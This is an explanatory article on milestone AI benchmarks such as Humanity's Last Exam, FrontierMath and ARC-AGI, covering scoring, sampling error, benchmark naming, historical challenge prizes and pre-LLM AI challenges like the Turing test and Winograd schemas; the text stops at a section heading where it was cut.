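# Benchmarks as milestones for AI capability: the history of hard tests and how long they last

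## What is a milestone benchmark, and what does its name promise?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, photographs to label, bugs in real software or puzzles on a grid. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to check whether a new method works, and journalists and officials use them to judge how far the technology has come.

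A milestone benchmark is one that its makers release while every AI system still fails it, presenting a good score as a landmark that will take years to reach. The best-known recent example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions released in January 2025 by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Its launch score, the best score by any AI system at release, was below 10%. FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) are also milestone benchmarks. The practice is much older than language models; chess served as AI's landmark for decades.

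### The parts of a benchmark

One task in Humanity's Last Exam is to say how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The answer key contains the number that the question's author wrote down in advance. Answer keys contain mistakes, and a system loses the point when it correctly answers a question whose key is wrong, so the highest score attainable in practice, called the ceiling, is often below 100%.

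The metric turns answers into a score. For Humanity's Last Exam it is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe using a second AI model as the judge, so that a decimal can match an equivalent fraction in the answer key. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that this exam, like most, gives no credit for "I don't know", so a system loses nothing by guessing. Another common metric counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, which can raise a score considerably without any change in the model. The harness, the software around a model during a test, sets the number of attempts as well as the model's tools and memory.

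A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on a benchmark's tasks, and it can vary widely with the group chosen. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, experts in the subject score about 65% and non-experts with web access about 34%, according to *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026). A system that scores 50% is therefore above "human level" if the baseline is non-experts, but below it if the baseline is experts.

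Human baselines are also expensive, so researchers limit how many questions people answer. *CIVI* (2026), a test of AI search agents on civic information, has 4,097 questions, but its human participants answered only 150 of them. They scored 92.7%, against 77.3% for the best model on the same 150. *AwarenessBench* (2026) has 14,381 items, but gave only 153 questions to 36 people: twelve high-school students, twelve PhD students and twelve engineers. It left out two parts of the benchmark on which everyone in a pilot scored 100%, and two more that it judged impossible to give to humans. These were sensible choices for a five-hour session, but the resulting comparison covers only the remaining parts. *Humanity's Last Exam* lists only models in its results table. It refers to an "expert human frontier" without giving a measured score for it, and no single expert could plausibly know the whole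 exam.

Many benchmarks also have a private test set of unpublished questions. Test questions on the public web can end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination, and the model may then recall answers it could not have worked out. If a system does much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones, it has probably been trained on the public ones or tuned to them. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set for this check.

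### Overtaken and saturated

News reports often say that AI has "beaten" a benchmark, which can mean either that the benchmark was overtaken or that it was saturated. A benchmark is overtaken once a system passes its human baseline or a threshold its makers set. It is saturated once the best systems score near its ceiling and their scores no longer show which is better.

On GPQA, a system overtakes human experts well before it saturates the test. A system that scores 70% has passed the experts, but about 30 points remain for distinguishing it from better systems. By contrast, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a broad multiple-choice exam, is saturated. The best models score above 90% on it, which Humanity's Last Exam gives as the reason for building a harder test. When people score close to the maximum on a test, a system may overtake them and saturate the test at nearly the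 same time.

Whether AI has overtaken a benchmark depends on which group of people it is compared with, while saturation depends only on whether the test still works. A benchmark with no human baseline and no stated threshold, which describes Humanity's Last Exam fairly well, can therefore saturate without anyone being able to say when AI overtook it.

### Why two points may mean nothing

A test's questions, say 500 of them, are a sample of the thousands its makers could have written. A system will by chance score higher on some samples than on others, and statisticians call this variation sampling error.

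Suppose one system answers 400 of 500 questions correctly (80%) and another answers 410 (82%). The standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For the first system, that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Adding and subtracting roughly twice the standard error gives the usual 95% confidence interval, which is 76.5% to 83.5% for the first system and 78.6% to 85.4% for the second. The standard error of the gap between them is about 2.5 points, which is larger than the gap itself. Two equally able systems would score at least two points apart about four times in ten. It would take close to 3,000 questions to make a gap that small hard to attribute to chance.

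This calculation treats the systems as if they had taken different tests. Since they took the same one, it is more precise to compare them only on the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. If there were 20 such questions and they split 15 to 5, the higher score probably reflects a real difference. A split of 60 to 50 gives the same ten-question lead but is almost no evidence of one. Published leaderboards rarely include the counts readers need to tell these cases apart.

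The makers' own leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam gives margins of error and lets models share a rank. In a mid-2026 snapshot reproduced in systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro share first place with 47.3% and 45.3%, each give or take 2.1 points. Scores also vary because the same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *CIVI* ran models three times on an identical set of 410 questions and found that a model's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 points on average.

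### Instrument, contest, milestone

People put the same test to several uses, and the uses make different demands on it.

A developer may want to use a benchmark as a measuring instrument. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes a team that refreshes its training data and sees a model drop 20 points on MMLU. The team knows from the drop that something broke, and the score itself hardly matters. Such a benchmark needs questions of graded difficulty, so that a modest change in ability changes the score.

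A buyer choosing between models, or a laboratory that wants to be seen winning, treats the test as a contest, in which rank matters more than the score itself. A contest needs common rules, a scorer everyone trusts, and large enough differences between the models' scores to rank them. El Filali and Bedar call rankings snapshots, valid only while the benchmark remains unsaturated and uncontaminated.

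A milestone benchmark is for people who want to know where the whole field stands. It focuses on a particular point on the scale and what it would mean for any system to reach it. El Filali and Bedar consider this the most fragile kind of evaluation because abilities such as reasoning have no agreed definition, even for humans. It also draws the most public attention.

A new milestone benchmark tends to measure progress poorly. When every system scores near zero, real improvements barely change the scores, and luck accounts for much of the difference between systems. The *Nature* article on Humanity's Last Exam acknowledges that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress". Yet designers aim for low launch scores. Ofir Press, one of the creators of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, recommends that the best models start somewhere between 0.1% and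 10%, and regards a test that opens at 80% as already dead. A milestone benchmark is therefore usually most informative in the middle of its life, after the first systems have risen clearly above zero and before they cluster near the maximum score.

### Names that announce an end

Far more people see a benchmark's name than read its paper. Most names are dull acronyms, but milestone benchmarks often have names that imply a claim, usually one broader than any in the paper.

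The clearest example is *Humanity's Last Exam*, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented as the "final closed-ended academic benchmark" of its kind. Closed-ended means that each question has one short answer that a grader can check. The researchers wrote that it might be the last academic exam that models need, but was far from the last benchmark. The title omits these limits. They predicted only that people would stop writing exams of this type because models would have exhausted them.

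The project was once called "Humanity's Last Stand", according to the newsletter FutureParty. Systems-analysis.ru says the organisers dropped a similar working title because it sounded too apocalyptic and suited an exam less well. Both accounts are second-hand, and Scale AI's announcement of the results doesn't mention an earlier title. In that announcement, two of the organisers talked about the test very differently. Summer Yue, Scale AI's director of research, said it "might be the ultimate test". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said "We will see how long that lasts" about the questions models still couldn't answer, and recalled how quickly models had beaten an earlier benchmark of his.

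Readers interpreted the name in different ways. A week after the release, VUB, a Brussels university with contributors to the exam, wrote that the title sounded dramatic but was no exaggeration. The Center for AI Policy's *Humanity's Last Exam* conceded that the name "might seem melodramatic" but, following the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, defended it because the exam would very likely be the last test of general knowledge that humans both write and score. Others thought the name sounded threatening. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* called it "ominous", and Texas A&M's *Don't Panic* (2026) reassured the public that the "apocalyptic name" did not mean the end of human relevance. The headline of Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* suggested that a top score might point to the first signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task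 a person can. Just below the headline, the article reported that experts warned against that conclusion.

The "last" in "Humanity's Last Exam" could mean the last exam of its type, the last one that humans would write, or the last obstacle before AGI. Phan and colleagues claim only the first. In their *Nature* article, they explicitly reject the AGI reading, stating that high accuracy alone would not suggest general intelligence or the ability to do research autonomously.

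By the time that article appeared in January 2026, the exam's makers had moved away from the name too. The new title is purely descriptive, the abstract uses "expert-level" where the preprint had "final", and the text spells out the original name only once before switching to "HLE". One of the exam's many co-authors, in Economist Writing Every Day's *Humanity's Last Exam in Nature*, was surprised to find the paper in print under a "more generic" title. The same post contains what may be the best defence of the original title. The writer suggests that once a model can answer every question people know the answer to, the next step is to ask it questions they can't answer themselves.

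Later benchmarks have imitated the name of *Humanity's Last Exam*. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) appeared seventeen months after it and sets professional tasks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long jobs using software tools. The possessive in the new title refers to those who take the exam, whereas in the earlier title it referred to those who set it. *Agents' Last Exam* describes itself as a "living benchmark" whose pool of tasks will keep growing, which is hard to reconcile with "last" in any ordinary sense. It is also meant to serve as an instrument for closing the gap between benchmark success and economic impact, "not merely as another leaderboard". The abstract makes a reasonable case for a new kind of test but doesn't argue that the test will be final. "Last" now seems to indicate little more than that a benchmark belongs to this genre.

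### Names that claim a frontier or a faculty

FrontierMath, which the research organisation Epoch AI released in November 2024, has a less theatrical but ambiguous name. "Frontier" could mean the edge of human mathematics or of what AI can do. The *Nature* article on Humanity's Last Exam uses the word both ways, placing its questions "at the frontier of human knowledge" and calling the strongest current models "frontier LLMs" (large language models). It also describes the questions in MMLU as former frontiers. If the word refers to what AI can do, the name starts to become outdated as soon as the benchmark is released.

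An automatically graded exam needs an answer key, and somebody has to know the answers to write the key. Such an exam can therefore test a system only up to the edge of what people know. If the benchmark's name refers to human knowledge, though, a reader may expect that a system which passes is making discoveries. Measuring discovery requires a test without an answer key.

Other benchmarks are named after the mental faculty they are supposed to measure. GLUE, from 2018, stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation and consists of nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. MMLU also has "understanding" in its name, and the name AwarenessBench implies even more. Readers can easily take the score on such a test as the amount of the faculty a system has, as if a system that scores 90% on a test of understanding understands nine-tenths of what it reads. Academics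 writing for the University of Sydney (2026) object to this inference. They argue that a bar exam predicts something about a human candidate because in people the knowledge needed to pass carries over to legal work, which may not be true of a language model.

ARC-AGI got its name in two stages. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published it in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. The later change to ARC-AGI distinguished it from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, an earlier collection of school science questions also called ARC, but it also put the loaded term "AGI" into every report of a score. Although the name could suggest otherwise, Chollet wrote in December 2024 that passing the test did not amount to achieving AGI. He regarded it as a tool for directing research towards the ability to learn new skills efficiently, which he considers the core of intelligence.

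### Names that answer an older test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game", in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark from 2022, takes its initials from "Beyond the Imitation Game". The rest of its title is about quantifying and extrapolating the capabilities of language models. The benchmark was meant to go beyond Turing's question of whether a machine could pass for a person, by measuring what models could do and predicting what they would soon be able to do.

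Humanity's Last Exam had become famous enough by late 2026 to get the same treatment. That November, Google researchers published Humanity's First Exam, which reversed the method as well as the title: its questions are easy for people and were built from ones that some model had got wrong. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), published a month earlier, consists of sequences to continue. One begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. The solver has to think of the months, spell each backwards, keep the first three letters and add the month's number. Titles like these promise rather little about progress, and only specialists are likely to recognize which earlier test the makers had in mind.

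### What a suffix changes

Benchmark makers seldom drop an established name. They add to it, and they use these additions for two kinds of change to the test, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

One response to high scores on a benchmark is to make the test harder. SuperGLUE followed GLUE in 2019, about a year after the original, because systems had already passed the score of non-expert humans and had little room left to improve. MMLU-Pro increased MMLU's four answer choices to as many as ten. Epoch AI added a Tier 4 of more difficult problems to FrontierMath, and ARC-AGI was followed by ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Of these labels, version numbers make it clearest that another version may follow.

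The other operation is cleaning. HLE-Verified, a 2026 re-examination of Humanity's Last Exam, certified 1,811 of the 2,500 public questions, some after repairs, and set the other 689 aside as uncertain, according to systems-analysis.ru. In September 2026 the exam's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Removing questions with wrong answer keys raises the highest score a model can reach, so a model's score can go up without the model improving. The name "Diamond" suggests a harder exam, which was partly true of GPQA Diamond. Its 198 questions were chosen at GPQA's original release because experts answered them correctly and most non-experts got them wrong. A 2025 score on Humanity's Last Exam and a late-2026 score on HLE-Diamond come from different sets of questions, so some of the rise between them may come from the change of set.

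## What did challenge problems do in other fields?

Long before AI benchmarks, governments, mathematicians and rich enthusiasts published goals that nobody could yet reach and invited anyone to try. Some offered an inducement prize, which promised money to whoever succeeded first. Others published lists of unsolved problems, posted puzzles, or ran regular contests whose answers no entrant could look up. It is usually clear when somebody met such a goal, but harder to tell whether the challenge sped up the solution, since people may have been working on the problem anyway.

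| Challenge | Goal | Reward | Set | Met | By |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude rewards | Find a ship's longitude to within half a degree | £20,000 | 1714 | 1761–64 | John Harrison |
| Kremer Prize | Fly a figure of eight on human power | £50,000 by 1973 | 1959 | 1977 | Paul MacCready's team |
| Riemann hypothesis | Prove or refute it | None in 1900, $1 million from 2000 | 1900 and 2000 | 2026 | Levent Alpöge with the AI model Claude |
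| RSA-129 | Factor a 129-digit number | $100 | 1977 | 1994 | Four coordinators and about 600 volunteers |
| CASP | Predict the shapes of proteins | None | 1994 | 2020 | AlphaFold team, DeepMind |

### Prizes for a clock and an aeroplane

In 1714 sailors could work out their latitude from the sun but had no reliable way to tell how far east or west they were. The British Parliament offered £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree of longitude on a voyage to the West Indies, and £20,000 for half a degree. One possible method was to carry a clock set to the time at home and compare it with local noon. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a clock that was wrong by two minutes would put the longitude off by half a degree. To win the larger prize on a six-week crossing, the clock could gain or lose only about three seconds a day.

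John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, built a clock accurate enough to find longitude at sea. His son William took it to Jamaica in 1761, but the Board of Longitude, which judged claims to the prize, then insisted on another voyage. The dispute over the conditions lasted until 1773, when Harrison was eighty and Parliament paid him most of the remaining prize money.

Historians disagree about how much the prize contributed. In *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, Burton and Nicholas (2017) assembled data on the inventors of marine chronometers, as these clocks came to be known. They argue that the prize drew in key inventors, the Board's progress payments helped pay for the research, and patents encouraged inventors to disclose their designs. Harrison lived on such payments for years, so in practice the prize worked partly as a grant. In an earlier version, *Prizes,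 Patents and the Search for Longitude*, Nicholas (2015) found that the timing of the payments had no systematic influence on entry or patenting, and that patents increased after the Board's time as inventors kept refining the chronometer.

The Board also backed a rival method, which used the Moon's position to tell the time. Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* describes how the Board turned to computing and publishing tables of the Moon's movements in *The Nautical Almanac*, which is still in print. A single payment to a winner would have been a poor way to fund this routine work.

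The effect of the Kremer Prize is easier to judge, because hardly anyone had another reason to build a pedal-powered aeroplane, whereas navies and merchants would have wanted a way to find longitude without any prize. Henry Kremer, a British industrialist, offered £5,000 in 1959 for a human-powered flight around two markers half a mile apart, and had raised the sum to £50,000 by 1973. The American engineer Paul MacCready owed about $100,000 after guaranteeing a loan for a relative's business that failed, and he noticed that the prize was worth roughly the same amount. Other teams had built elegant machines that took months to repair after a crash. MacCready's *Gossamer Condor*, made of aluminium tubing and plastic film, could fly again within a day or so, which let his team try far more designs. It won in August 1977, and Kremer's money probably deserves much of the credit.

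### Lists of open problems

At a congress in Paris in 1900, the German mathematician David Hilbert presented ten problems for the new century, and the published list had 23. He offered no prize money for solving them. Max Dehn solved the third problem, about cutting up solid shapes, within the year. Others ended in ways Hilbert had not expected. The tenth, for example, asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. The sixth, which asked for axioms for physics, is so broad that mathematicians still can't agree on what would count as solving it.

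The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, announced seven Millennium Prize Problems in Paris in May 2000, with $1 million for each. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says the prizes were meant to show the public that mathematics still has important unsolved problems, to stress the value of working on the deepest ones, and to recognise historic achievements. None of these aims is quite the same as getting the problems solved sooner. The only prize awarded so far was for the Poincaré conjecture, a question about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman had been working towards it since the 1990s and began posting his proof in 2002. The institute offered him the money in 2010, and he turned it down.

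Only the Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers, and conjectured that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part ½. For prime numbers, this means that they are spread about as evenly as one could hope. The integral of 1/ln t up to x, written li(x), is a good estimate of π(x), the number of primes up to x. The hypothesis holds exactly when the error |π(x) − li(x)| is never more than a constant times √x · ln x.

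On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Faisal (2026), in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof*, reports that the communities who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day, expressing "full confidence" that it was correct. Another Millennium Prize problem had been solved ten weeks earlier. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes how OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents to a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down by producing a singularity. This proof also passed a check in Lean.

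The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet paid for either. Its rules require publication in a refereed journal or similar outlet, then at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The institute holds that acceptance should come from understanding, and it expects getting from the verified Riemann proof to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. In 2000, nearly every correct proof was understood by some mathematician, so the rules hardly needed to distinguish correctness from understanding.

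The lists made already famous problems better known, and may have helped young mathematicians and AI companies decide what to attempt. But mathematicians had wanted to settle the Riemann hypothesis for four decades before Hilbert listed it, and Alpöge had hoped to work on it since his student days. The $1 million prize seems to have mattered very little.

### A number in a magazine

RSA is an encryption method named after its inventors, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit product, later called RSA-129, and the inventors offered $100 to anyone who could decrypt it. Gardner reported Rivest's estimate that factoring a number of about this size would take 40 quadrillion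 years.

The challenge was solved after seventeen years. Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland recruited some 600 volunteers over the internet, who ran the calculation for several months on about 1,600 machines, including two fax machines. By April 1994 they had found the factors and decrypted the message, "The Magic Words are Squeamish Ossifrage".

People often tell this story as a lesson in how badly experts underestimate progress, but the estimate was wrong on 1977 knowledge too. In the paper that introduced their method in 1978, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman gave the number of steps needed to factor n, by the best algorithm they knew, as roughly

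exp(√(ln n · ln ln n)).

For RSA-129, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, or 20,000 years at the paper's assumed speed of a million steps a second. The magazine's figure was about two trillion times larger. The 1994 team estimated its effort at 5,000 MIPS-years, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ machine instructions. Steps and instructions are different units, but the formula was clearly a decent guide to the amount of work. The inventors could not have foreseen that hundreds of strangers would lend their computers.

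In 1991 RSA Laboratories published a longer list, with numbers from 100 to 617 digits, to track how hard factoring was. Researchers factored a 100-digit number within two weeks. The company later offered up to $200,000 for the larger numbers and ended the challenge in 2007. Researchers kept working through the list without prizes and factored a 250-digit number in 2020, but most of the larger numbers remain unfactored. The list was useful mainly for measuring progress, because anyone choosing the length of an encryption key could see how large a number the best teams had factored. The numbers ranged from easier to harder, and checking an answer took one multiplication.

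### A blind test every two years

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. By the early 1990s several groups said they could predict the shape from the amino acid sequence, but they often tested their methods on proteins whose shapes they already knew.

In 1994 the computational biologist John Moult and colleagues set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, to settle such claims. Every two years the organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just worked out, or soon will, but haven't published. Teams submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results without knowing which team made each prediction. Contamination is very unlikely because the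 answers aren't public when the teams submit.

The main score, the global distance test, lays the predicted structure over the real one and counts how many amino acids are close to their true positions:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 30% within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and 90% within 8 scores 65. Using several distances gives credit for getting the rough shape right, so the score could show progress long before anyone's predictions were accurate. Moult has suggested that a score of about 90 is comparable with experimental results.

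On the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to use as a template, the winning team's median score stayed around 40 for most of the decade up to 2016. In 2018 the London AI company DeepMind entered its system AlphaFold, which came first with a score near 60 in that category and made the best prediction for 25 of 43 targets, compared with three for the runner-up. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 across all proteins, and Moult declared the problem largely solved for single proteins.

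AlphaFold learned from a public archive of about 170,000 protein structures, which experimenters had built up over half a century, and from large databases of gene sequences. CASP did not supply this data, but its 2016 round had publicly shown that neural networks could predict which parts of a protein chain touch each other, and DeepMind's first system developed this idea further. CASP also let a newcomer from outside the field prove in one round that its method worked, to judges with no stake in the result.

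### Do prizes cause innovation?

Such histories leave out what would have happened without the challenge. Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that designs and runs prizes, concedes in a review of the research that evidence on this point is still thin, even though it has an interest in saying otherwise.

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) is the most thorough attempt to measure how prizes affect innovation. It studies the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held an annual show from 1839 to 1939 where engineers tested ploughs, reapers and steam engines. The society announced a year ahead which kinds of machine would compete for prizes. The economists collected 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards, sorted them into twelve categories of technology, and matched them against more than 900,000 British patents. They then tested whether a category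 attracted more entries and patents in years when it had more prizes on offer.

Prizes attracted entries. Doubling the total prize money in a category raised the number of entrants by 7%, and each additional medal raised it by 12%. Doubling the number of cash awards while holding their average value fixed brought 23% more entrants, but making the awards larger brought slightly fewer. A typical cash prize was only about a third of the sale price of a single winning machine, so manufacturers apparently wanted the society's mark of approval, which they could advertise.

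The effect on invention is less certain. Brunt and colleagues found no detectable effect of prizes on the number of patents over the whole century, but they did find one for 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed schedule. They trust these years most because the society set the schedule in advance, so it could not direct prizes to whatever technology was already fashionable. In this period, an additional medal was associated with 8% more patents in its category and 18% more patents that their owners later paid to renew, a rough sign of value. Doubling the prize money added less than 1%.

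The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't explain the results for other years. If the society had favored fashionable technologies in those years, the estimates should have been too high, yet they are close to zero. The economists suggest that prizes may have mattered less as communications improved. That could explain the later decades, but they also found no effect for 1853 to 1880, a period that includes the rotation years. The positive result therefore rests on 159 observations from a single scheme, and some of the medal effects weaken once the calculation includes prize money.

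Prizes might also just move inventors from one kind of machine to another. Brunt and colleagues followed people who entered or patented repeatedly and found no significant tendency to switch towards categories with prizes. They concluded that redirection could not explain the increase. But in the abstract of the journal version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), they allow that redirection explains part of it.

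Khan's *Prestige and Profit* is less favourable about a different British body, the Royal Society of Arts. Khan matched several thousand of its prizes with patent records from 1750 to 1850 and found that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. The rules may explain some of the difference, since the Society of Arts at first refused prizes to patented inventions, while the agricultural society let inventors have both.

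Modern prizes are larger, and researchers can interview the entrants. In *Grand Innovation Prizes* (2012), Murray, Stern and colleagues followed the Progressive Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for cars that could be manufactured commercially and travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. The contest drew 111 teams with 136 vehicles, according to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012). The teams' combined spending far exceeded the purse, and three teams each spent more than they could have won. Many told the researchers that they wanted publicity, new markets or fun, and that winning was not a significant motive. This is good evidence about why people enter, but without a comparison group it can't show how many would have built efficient cars anyway.

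### What let a challenge steer

The size of the reward explains little of a challenge's effect. CASP organised a field for decades without prize money, while $1 million per problem probably changed few mathematicians' plans. Whether capable people were already trying seems to matter more. According to Challenge Works' summary of a study by Luciano Kay, the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight mostly sped up work already under way, whereas a $2 million contest for lunar landers started work in a niche where nobody had been active.

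Feedback before the final success matters too. Every two years, teams in CASP learned how they had done, and the agricultural society's judges published detailed reports after each trial. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal because no machine could bind sheaves of corn well enough, and a year later they gave it to an improved model from one of the same manufacturers. The Millennium problems provide no such feedback, so a mathematician who gets halfway to a proof relies on colleagues to judge the work.

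A challenge can steer effort too narrowly. Entrants have a reason to meet the stated target and neglect whatever the rules leave out, such as cost or ease of manufacture. In its review, Challenge Works gives this as the economic case for letting winners keep their patents, so that they still gain from making a product people want. The Automotive X Prize let winners keep their inventions and tried to write commercial production into its rules, but none of the winning cars went into mass production.

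## Which challenges did AI set itself before large language models?

AI researchers have set themselves public goals since 1950, before the field had a name. Some of the best-known early goals involved board games, a desert race, a football match and an ordinary conversation. All of them predate large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text.

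| Challenge | Goal | Set | Expected | Met | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass for a person in typed conversation | 1950 | About 2000 | 2025 (disputed) | Language model playing a character |
| Chess | Beat the world champion | 1950 | By 1968 | 1997 | Very fast search through possible moves |
| Go | Beat a top professional | No single date | No agreed date | 2016 | Neural networks guiding a search |
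| RoboCup | Beat the human World Cup winners at football | 1997 | By 2050 | Not yet | – |
| DARPA Grand Challenge | Drive across a desert without human help | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | Laser sensors and machine learning |
| Netflix Prize | Predict film ratings 10% more accurately | 2006 | By 2011 | 2009 | Blend of hundreds of models |
| ImageNet | Name objects in photographs (no threshold) | 2010 | No date | Human baseline passed in 2015 | Deep neural networks |
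| Winograd Schema Challenge | Resolve ambiguous pronouns as well as people do | 2011 | No date | 2019 | Language model with extra training |

### Passing for a person

Turing expected computers to play his imitation game well in about fifty years. He thought an average judge would then have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. Many people later treated this forecast as a pass mark, so a machine passed if it fooled 30% of judges.

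Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, turned the game into a yearly contest in 1991. He offered $100,000 for a program that passed a full version of the test. A smaller award went each year to the entrant that seemed most human, however weak it was, so programmers could win it with jokes, changes of subject and prepared lines. Nobody had won the main prize when the contests stopped after 2019. At a separate event in 2014, the chatbot Eugene Goostman posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd English and patchy knowledge. It fooled a third of the judges, and the organisers announced that it had passed the test.

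Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a much more careful version of the test with 284 students and online workers. In each five-minute game, a judge messaged a person and an AI system side by side. Over 1,023 games, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. The researchers had told both models to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With only a minimal instruction to seem human, the models won 36% and 38% of their games, respectively.

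Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if judges do no better than chance. Inattentive judges would also produce that result, so the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. ELIZA won 23% of its games, which suggests that most judges were trying. Among the online workers it won 27%, close enough to the popular 30% mark to show that the mark is a weak standard.

The judges mostly made small talk. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and they most often cited the witness's writing style as the reason for their verdict. By contrast, Turing's sample questions included asking for a sonnet, an addition problem and a chess problem. The 2025 result is therefore good evidence that people can't spot a well-instructed chatbot in a short conversation, but much weaker evidence about how well the chatbot thinks.

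In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) call claims that AI has passed the test premature. They followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person. Jones and Bergen tested a newer model and found that the prompt it was given made a large difference, so both results may well be right.

### A test made of pronouns

The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test that a program couldn't pass by dodging questions. His Winograd Schema Challenge, published in 2011, used pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In the most famous pair, one sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", and the other replaces "large" with "small". Readers know at once that "it" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The grammar is the same in both, so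 readers must be using what they know about fitting things into containers.

The test gives a system one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as always choosing the nearer noun works half the time. People score around 95%. The writers also tried to exclude sentences that a system could solve by word association. They would have rejected a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

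*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) is a first-hand account, as Ernest Davis wrote most of the challenge's sentences. He wrote about three pairs an hour, and the standard collection never reached 300 sentences. The only formal contest, held at an AI conference in 2016, used sixty pronoun questions taken from published texts. Six systems entered, and the best scored 58%. Most of the other teams had programmed in only the facts needed for the published examples, which didn't help with new ones.

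Scores then rose very quickly. A system first beat chance on the original sentences in 2018, with 57.1%, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, reached 72.5% with colleagues in May 2019, and another group reached 90.1% that November. Both groups took a language model already trained on a large body of text and trained it further on many similar pronoun questions. In one common version, the software replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and chooses the sentence that the model rates as more probable.

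In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the sentences without any progress on understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it, which is more or less what Kocijan did. Kocijan and colleagues concede that the critics were right, and that solving these sentences can't substitute for commonsense reasoning.

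The test itself was part of the problem. Other researchers found that simple word associations settled 37 of its 273 sentences, although the writers had tried to prevent this. Those sentences can't explain the whole result, because a system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, roughly the 2018 figure but far below 90%. The later systems had clearly learned something that worked on most of the other sentences, even if it wasn't what Levesque had in mind. When another group used stricter scoring and corrected for flaws in the data and training, the models' performance dropped significantly.

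### Chess by looking ahead

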